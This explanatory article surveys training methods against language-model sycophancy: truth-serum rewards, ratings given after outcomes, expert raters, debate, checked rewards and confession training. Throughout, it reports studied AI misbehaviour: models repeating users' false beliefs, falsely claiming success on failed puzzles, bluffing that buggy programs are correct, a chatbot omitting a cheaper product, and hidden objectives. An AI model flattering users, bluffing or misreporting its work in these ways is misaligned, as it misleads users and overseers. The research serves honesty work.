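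Training can make a model's answers depend less on the user's opinion. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, asked models true-or-false questions with and without the user's opinion, and counted how often the answer changed. One method they tested, first proposed in 2023, trains the model to give the correct answer whatever the user says. It reduced changed answers to 1% of the test questions and raised accuracy by 22 percentage points when the user stated an opinion. But it needs the correct answers for training. Using the model's own answer to the question without the opinion would remove that requirement, but it would teach the model to repeat its existing errors consistently.

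Reducing sycophancy on one kind of question may not reduce it on others. According to Papadatos and Freedman, the original 2023 experiments reduced sycophancy on survey questions about language research but not on questions about politics or philosophy.

A model can also become consistent by ignoring the question. In two of Mytsyk and colleagues' training runs, the model gave the same answer with and without the user's statement. Its sycophancy score was close to perfect, but its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. For one of these runs, the researchers chose an earlier version of the model by hand, and they needed the correct answers to see which version was still accurate.

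### Asking the reward model for the truth

A reward model may contain information that an answer is false and still score it highly, because it is trained to predict what people prefer. In their 2023 experiments, Sharma and colleagues changed that prediction by inserting a request for truthful answers before each conversation. People presumably value truth more after asking for it, so a reward model that has learned this should score corrections higher. The model's weights stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from information it already contained.

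The request led the preference model to select truthful answers somewhat more often when it chose among 4,096 answers to each misconception from a model prompted to be sycophantic, but still less often than a judge that always preferred the truth. The preference model may have lacked the information to identify some of the misconceptions as false, or it may still have given too much weight to persuasive writing.

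The modern equivalent is a language model used as a judge, which can be instructed to put accuracy first. The instruction works only if the judge can recognize the truth and uses that ability when scoring answers. It doesn't help when the judge shares the user's misconception.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, rewards people for reporting their opinions honestly when nobody can check the answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted.

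Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share of people who give answer $k$, and let $\bar{y}_k$ be the geometric mean of their predictions of that share. A person who gives answer $k$ and predicts shares $y_j$ receives

$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}}_{\text{information score}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}.$$

The information score is positive when the answer is surprisingly common. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

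Suppose ten people say whether antibiotics cure colds. Four say no, and each of them predicts that 30% will say no. The other six say yes, and each of them predicts that 10% will say no.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 40% | 15.5% | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.92 |
| Yes | 60% | 81.4% | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.62 |

Most people gave the false answer, but the true one earns more because it was more common than expected. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true. If antibiotics did cure colds and the same ten people gave the same responses, each answer would get the same score as before, so the false answer would earn more.

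People have an incentive to answer honestly because they can treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence that others share it. They will therefore expect their own answer to be more common than the group as a whole predicts, which makes it the best answer to report.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) explains the payment in terms of mutual information. In an honest group, the average information score measures how much a person's answer reveals about everyone's opinions, beyond what another person's answer already reveals. Random or careless answers reveal less, so they lower the average score. But if everyone swapped yes and no, their answers would reveal just as much. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a broad class of payment rules cannot make honesty pay strictly more than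 such consistent relabelling, unless the person running the scheme already knows how opinions are likely to be distributed.

Prelec's guarantee also depends on the strong assumptions that the group is infinitely large, that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, and that people with different opinions make different predictions.

### Training a model with the truth serum

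Mytsyk and colleagues replaced the people with 64 responses from one language model to the same prompt. Each prompt contained a true-or-false question and the user's opinion, and each response contained an answer and a prediction. They scored the responses with Prelec's rule and trained the model to produce more of those that scored above the group's average. The reward didn't use correct answers or human ratings.

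The central theorem compares a response that reports the model's own opinion with one that repeats the user's view. If all the other responses are honest, the honest response earns zero on average, and the sycophantic one earns less than zero when the group is large enough. The theorem's second part covers groups in which each response has a fixed chance of repeating the user's view. Honest responses still earn more, provided that the predictions account for the sycophantic ones.

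That condition may not hold early in training. Suppose 30% of honest responses would be "yes", but sycophancy raises the share to 60%. If the predictions are still 30%, repeating the user's "yes" earns an information score of 0.69. The researchers expected sycophancy to rise until the predictions caught up, and it rose temporarily in four of the five runs that used some form of the reward. The theorem also does not prove that training reduces sycophancy, because it compares average rewards and does not describe how the model changes during training.

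The experiments used 800 questions for training and 100 for testing. With SmolLM3-3B, a model with three billion parameters, the user's statement changed 23% of answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy when the statement was present rose from 80% to 93%. The table compares these results with those of other methods on the same model. It gives changes in accuracy because the untrained model's results varied slightly between runs.

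| Training method | Uses correct answers? | Answers changed by the user's statement, after training | Change in accuracy with the statement | Change in accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | No | 4% | +13 points | −2 points |
| Correct answer whatever the user says | Yes | 1% | +22 points | +1 point |
| Adjusting selected parts of the network | Yes | 3% | +19 points | +2 points |
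| Reasoning found by search (SMART) | Yes | 17% | 0 | −1 point |
| Reinforcement learning on correctness | Yes | 5% | +17 points | 0 |

The truth serum did almost as well as the best methods that used correct answers, though it took about eighty times as much computation as the ones that used the least. Accuracy did not improve on questions asked without the user's statement, so the model seems to have learned no new facts but become better at keeping to those it had already learned.

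The result did not carry over well to other models. With the ordinary prompt, the share of changed answers rose by one to three points on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. It fell by nine points on Phi-3, but this was the run in which the researchers chose the version by hand. In a separate test, all five models held their positions longer under repeated pressure, and the improvement was statistically significant for three. Each result comes from a single training run.

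It is also unclear whether the theory explains the success on SmolLM3. Rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions lowered the rate of changed answers by 14 points, even though that reward doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have helped, since it included the information that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward. Robust Bayesian truth serum, a related rule whose guarantee of honesty also holds for small groups, did not reduce sycophancy. The researchers conjecture that giving larger rewards for rarer answers makes the difference, but acknowledge that the rules also differed in how noisy their rewards were.

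### When most samples share an error

Suppose the model has learned that antibiotics cure colds, and 90% of its responses say so. The truth serum's rewards then depend on what share the responses predict. If the predicted share is 80%, the false answer earns an information score of 0.12 and the true one earns −0.69. If it is 95%, the false answer earns −0.05 and the true one earns 0.69. Training could move the model toward either answer, regardless of the facts about colds. If all 64 responses give the false answer and predict that the others will too, every score is zero and training has nothing to reinforce.

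Mytsyk and colleagues give an example in which repeating the user's view scores higher than honesty. The model's own opinion matches the user's in 90% of responses, but the predictions stay near 50%. Always repeating the user's view earns an average information score of 0.59, versus 0.37 for reporting the model's own opinion. This is consistent with the theorem because the advantage it proves for honesty is an average over many questions. They point out that repeating the user does the least damage here, since the model already believes what the user said. But if that shared belief is false, the reward strengthens it.

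Other rewards based on agreement between samples have the same weakness. Mytsyk and colleagues cite *Consensus is not verification* (2026), which found that majority voting among a model's answers did not consistently improve accuracy and could amplify shared misconceptions. They also say that their own reward would preserve a model's false beliefs. Their main experiment was a weak test of this problem because SmolLM3 made few errors, answering 93% of the test questions correctly after training.

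## What extra information would make the reward favour the truth?

A reward built only from a model's own samples can't correct a mistake that the samples share. Correcting it requires evidence that would be different if the facts were different, such as a test result or the judgement of someone who knows the subject. This evidence can enter training as a single number, even a satisfaction rating, if users find out the truth before rating the answer.

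### Ratings from users who find out

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models this effect in the news business. In the model, customers are unsure how good a news source is, and a report that matches what they already expected gives them some reason to think the source is good. Firms therefore slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs to build a reputation, even though this can leave everyone worse off. They slant less when customers get independent evidence of what really happened.

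The earlier example of a user who rates the chatbot as a whole shows how much evidence it takes. That user was 80% sure that antibiotics cure colds, and put the chance that the chatbot was a good one at 60% if it agreed and 34% if it corrected them. Once the user learns the truth about antibiotics, the estimate becomes 64% for a chatbot that corrected them and 17% for one that agreed. If users rate the chatbot by this estimate, and a share $q$ of them learn the truth before rating, the truthful answer gets the higher average rating when

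$$0.34(1-q) + 0.64\,q \;>\; 0.60(1-q) + 0.17\,q.$$

This holds when $q$ is above about 35%.

The calculation assumes that users are equally likely to learn the truth after either answer. In practice, many learn it only by acting on the false answer. Someone who skips the antibiotics after a correction gets no proof that the advice was right. The table shows how many users must learn the truth in each case for the reward to favour it, ignoring anything they might infer from receiving no evidence either way.

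| Initial confidence in the false belief | Share who must find out, if they can after either answer | Share who must find out, if they can only after the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 22% |
| 80% | 35% | 59% |
| 95% | 46% | 89% |

Later ratings therefore work worst for the users who are most firmly mistaken.

### Simulating the consequences

Liang and colleagues simulate consequences, because waiting for real ones is slow and some are harmful. A language model playing a customer talks to a shopping chatbot and decides what to buy. A simulator then works out whether the product meets the customer's requirement. A simulated judge chooses between two chatbots' service only after this step.

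The order matters because a rating given right after a conversation depends on how the rater expects things to turn out, and the chatbot can make those expectations too optimistic. If developers leave the conversation out of the simulator's input, the chatbot can't skew the simulated outcome in the same way, so it gains nothing by overselling a product.

In one set of simulations, Liang and colleagues scored the customer's benefit as −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. A Llama 2 model trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71. When ratings were given after the outcome, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and benefit rose to 0.18.

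The shopping experiment with 200 people compared chatbots trained in these two ways:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after buyers learned the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a reward based on those ratings would hardly have separated them. The later ratings differed by more than a point. Both sets of ratings are scalar rewards that measure satisfaction, so the difference is good evidence against the general claim that a satisfaction score cannot favor truthful answers.

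This result depends on having the facts. Each product came with a table of its features, so whether a television had 8K resolution had a definite answer. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own, smaller model as the simulator, the average benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than with immediate ratings. The simulation removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead the rater, but it doesn't correct the simulator's errors. A simulator that had learned that antibiotics cure colds would produce patients who recovered because they took antibiotics.

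Simulated judges may also differ from real ones. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated judge's choices with the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and the two matched in all ten. With so few scenarios, this result is still consistent with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%.

The evidence that the training reduces sycophancy outside shopping is slight. On a general test of how far answers shift with the user's stated preferences, where lower is better, the model scored 0.685 before the training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on later ones. The improvement on hallucination tests was larger, from an average of 0.44 to 0.50.

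A later rating based only on the purchased product discourages false claims about that product, but it doesn't discourage leaving out alternatives. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had one for \$950 and another for \$770, but the chatbot presented the \$950 model as the only suitable one. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so a buyer who never learned about the cheaper model would have no reason to complain.

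### When the consequences never show

A rating can reflect only what happens before the user gives it. Liang and colleagues put a limit on how much this leaves out. Suppose each step into the future counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the step before, and the benefit in any one step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. If the rater sees $N$ steps, the consequences they miss can change the comparison between two courses of action by at most

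$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and benefits between 0 and 1, this is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty, where the largest possible difference is 10. Waiting long enough therefore makes the rating as good as one based on the full consequences, but only if the false answer has consequences that the user can observe and trace back to it.

Many false answers have no consequences for the user. Someone who is told the wrong month for Napoleon's death will probably never act on it. If a user takes a chatbot's investment advice and loses money, they can't easily tell whether the advice was bad or they were unlucky.

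Consequences can also support the false belief. Suppose the user who is 80% sure that antibiotics help with colds thinks that 95% of people who take them for a cold recover within a week, compared with 60% of those who don't. The user takes the pills and recovers within a week. By Bayes' rule, they should now be 86% sure, and they may rate the agreeable answer higher than before. One patient's recovery can't show whether antibiotics help, because that requires comparing people who took them with people who didn't.

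### Raters who know more

If developers can ask someone who already knows the facts, they don't have to wait for users to learn them. Even a few experts could make a large difference. When 52% of raters prefer the truthful answer, the earlier bound requires about 5,800 comparisons to reduce the risk of a misleading majority to 1%. When 90% prefer it, the same bound requires only 15.

Adding some expert ratings to those of ordinary raters can also make the reward favour the truthful answer. Suppose 55% of ordinary raters prefer the agreeable answer and 90% of experts prefer the truthful one. The truthful answer wins most comparisons once experts supply more than about 11% of them.

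Someone has to choose which messages to send to the experts. If false beliefs appear in 5% of messages, an expert who reads a random sample will spend most of their time on messages where truth and agreement don't conflict. An ordinary rater could select the messages instead, but would overlook the misconceptions they share with the user. The experts would also need instructions to judge the facts rather than the user's likely reaction.

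Sources can also inform raters who have time to use them. The judges in Wen and colleagues' reading task had the passage but too little time to read most of it. A reward model can read the whole passage, and when Fluri and colleagues gave the passage to both the reward model and the chat model, the chat model learned to answer more accurately.

Debate is meant to shorten the judge's task. Two models argue for different answers and attack each other's cases, and the judge decides who won. A judge who couldn't assess a whole answer may still be able to assess one specific objection to it. In the reading task, an opponent could point to the hundred words that contradict a claim, and the judge could read them in under half a minute.

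Debate helps only if lies are easier to expose than to defend. A judge who can't check an invented statistic or a selective quotation, like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, has to go by which debater sounds more convincing. The debate then has the same weakness as an ordinary rating. If both models have wrongly learned that antibiotics cure colds, neither will raise the objection the judge needs.

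### Rewards that check the answer

Developers do not need raters when they can check an answer against a reference answer, or with a program's tests or proof-checking software. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reward from such a checker is biased towards agreement, someone has specified the checker badly, because a correct one would tell right answers from wrong ones. The same bias in a reward learned from preferences reflects what raters prefer.

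A checker still gives the same reward to behaviors that differ only in ways it doesn't examine. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on an arithmetic puzzle that involved combining four numbers to reach a target. The model had first learned from examples to report its failures. The reward then depended only on solving the puzzle, so when the model failed, admitting it earned no more than staying silent or claiming success.

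Across 20 runs of the same training procedure, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles. They admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures, and presented a wrong answer as correct in 9% to 28% of failures.

The trained models admitted 63% of their failures on average, close to the starting model's 68%. Ten runs finished above the starting rate and ten below. The tie argument therefore roughly predicts the average, but not any particular run. These runs had no KL penalty to hold them near the base policy, so small chance differences could grow. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer divided up the same calculations, which altered nothing but rounding. The share of failures admitted ranged from 19% to 85%.

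Penalising models for drifting from the starting model on failed puzzles made the runs much more similar, but the small models then solved fewer puzzles. Like any KL penalty, this would preserve a habit of claiming success just as effectively if the starting model had one.

### How a checked reward can teach bluffing

Some claims can be checked in only one direction. Suppose a user believes that their program works when it has a bug. One input on which it fails proves the user wrong, but no number of passed tests proves a program correct. A developer who wants the model to be able to give either verdict therefore has to reward it for saying that a program works, even though nobody can fully confirm that.

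Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out what such a reward teaches. In their setup, the model earns $b$ for calling a program correct, whether it is or not. It earns $r$ for calling the program buggy if it also gives an input that exposes the bug. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays $b$. The honest verdict pays $r$ only when the model finds a working input, which happens with probability $p$, so it pays $pr$ on average. The honest verdict therefore pays more when

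$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

One coding model found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts before reinforcement learning. For that model, the reward for the honest verdict has to be more than 1.36 times the reward for the bluff. If the two rewards were equal, training would favor bluffing, even though the checker never accepted a false report of a bug.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven settings, covering code, grade-school mathematics and small logic problems about whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They counted a run as collapsed if, by the end, the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where a bluff was possible. No run with $pr/b$ above 1 collapsed. In six of the settings, they found a reward low enough to make every run collapse.

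Below the threshold, the result depended on whether the model could improve in time. Bluffing becomes more common at first, but if the checker rewards only valid reports, the remaining attempts get better and $p$ rises. To test this explanation, the researchers ran nine matched pairs of runs, replacing the checker in one run of each pair with a "lottery" that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the rate the starting model would have earned. All nine lottery runs collapsed. With the checker, five runs became much less honest at first but recovered to at least 60% honest verdicts by the end, and two ended between recovery and collapse.

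The threshold leaves out the model's training on programs that really are correct. There, "correct" is the right verdict, and learning to give it makes the model more likely to give it on buggy programs as well. Bottman and Oblomkov's fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa.$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the pull from correct programs. This pull weakens as the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs. A model trained just above the basic threshold can therefore become less honest before it recovers. When $pr/b$ was 1.25, both coding models almost stopped reporting bugs, and they were still recovering when training ended.

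Rewarding bug reports too heavily causes the opposite error. With $pr/b$ at 3, the two coding models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. Such models would often tell users that working programs were broken. At a ratio of 2, neither model showed this decline by the end of training.

The models still carried information about the truth when they bluffed. For one type of logic problem, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the model's internal activations before training. In ten models that later collapsed, the same probe still ranked a problem with a valid conclusion above one with an invalid conclusion 92 to 99% of the time.

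The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, and each coding result comes from a single run. The researchers also deliberately rewarded bluffs that hidden tests could have exposed, as a stand-in for bugs that real tests miss. The experiments show how a partly checked reward can go wrong, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

### Paying for "I don't know"

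The same arithmetic applies when a model may decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns more on average by answering when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda < \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, a model loses nothing by guessing. In Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics experiment, the model answered correctly 70.1% of the time, so admitting ignorance would score better on average once the penalty exceeded about 2.3. The model kept answering in a run with a penalty slightly above that threshold, about 2.9, but with a penalty of about 9 it learned to claim ignorance of problems it could often solve.

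Bottman and Oblomkov also cite Song and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning made models less willing to refuse mathematics problems that have no answer. Adding such problems to the training, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored that willingness. Questions based on a false belief may need similar treatment, because a model trained only on sound questions has never been rewarded for rejecting a question.

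Even a well-chosen penalty doesn't guarantee that the model will correct the user. If the model is unsure about antibiotics, it may learn to say so, which is honest but doesn't correct the user's belief.

### Weighing truth against satisfaction

Developers who can score truth don't have to give up on satisfaction. They can measure the two separately and add them:

$$r = w_T\,T + w_S\,S.$$

Here $T$ and $S$ are the scores for truth and satisfaction, each between 0 and 1, and the weights $w_T$ and $w_S$ add up to 1. The truthful answer earns more when

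$$w_T\,(T_{\text{truthful}} - T_{\text{agreeable}}) \;>\; w_S\,(S_{\text{agreeable}} - S_{\text{truthful}}).$$

Suppose the agreeable antibiotics answer scores 0.9 for satisfaction and the truthful one scores 0.5. If a fact-checker gives them truth scores of 0 and 1, the truthful answer earns the higher reward when the truth score has more than about 29% of the weight. If the fact-checker is unsure and gives them 0.5 and 0.6, the truth score needs more than 80% of the weight.

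With a perfect fact-checker, giving truth more than half the weight would make the reward favour true answers over false ones on every prompt, because the satisfaction scores of two answers can never differ by more than 1. Satisfaction would then only affect the choice between true answers, for example by favouring a kind correction over a curt one. If the checker is imperfect, a heavier weight also gives its mistakes more influence. If its reference source repeats the myth about antibiotics, putting more weight on the checker's score pushes the model further towards the myth.

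Multiplying the truth and satisfaction scores instead of adding them would remove the need to choose weights, since a false answer would get no reward however much the user liked it. But a partly true answer could still get a higher reward than a fully true one. For example, an answer that scored 0.5 for truth and 0.9 for satisfaction would get 0.45, while a fully true answer that scored 0.4 for satisfaction would get 0.40.

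With separate scores for truth and satisfaction, developers can see when a model's truth score falls as its satisfaction score rises, even if the total stays the same, as it might. They still have to decide how much weight to give each score.

### Rewarding an honest report separately

A developer can also leave the main answer's reward unchanged and reward honesty separately. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's work on "confessions" (2025), in which a model writes an answer and then a separate report on it. The reward for the report depends on its honesty, not on how well the model did the task. According to the same paper, the trained models seldom fail to report misbehavior.

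Keeping the two rewards separate matters because lowering the main answer's reward after a confession would discourage the model from reporting its mistakes. A model that told a user antibiotics would cure their cold could keep the reward for pleasing them and get another for reporting that the claim was false. But the answer would still be false, and a user who never saw the report would still believe it. The report is therefore more useful to developers looking for sycophancy than to the user.

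*Spilling the Beans* (2025) teaches a similar habit with examples instead of a reward. In one, a user asks for the term for cell death caused by injury or disease. If the model has answered "necrosis", which is correct, it then confirms that it was telling the truth, and if it has answered "apoptosis", it admits that it wasn't. According to *Split Personality Training*, models trained this way also became more likely to admit to hidden objectives that researchers had given them.

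Whoever wrote these examples had to know that the term was "necrosis". Grading a confession about antibiotics takes the same kind of knowledge. A grader who shared the user's belief would think the model had nothing to confess and would mark it down for admitting a mistake.

Both methods train the same weights that produce the model's ordinary answers, so *Split Personality Training* warns that they could in theory make those answers worse. The paper's own method puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights, which stay switched off while the model writes its main answer. This protects the model's other abilities, but training the reporter therefore can't make the main answer more truthful.
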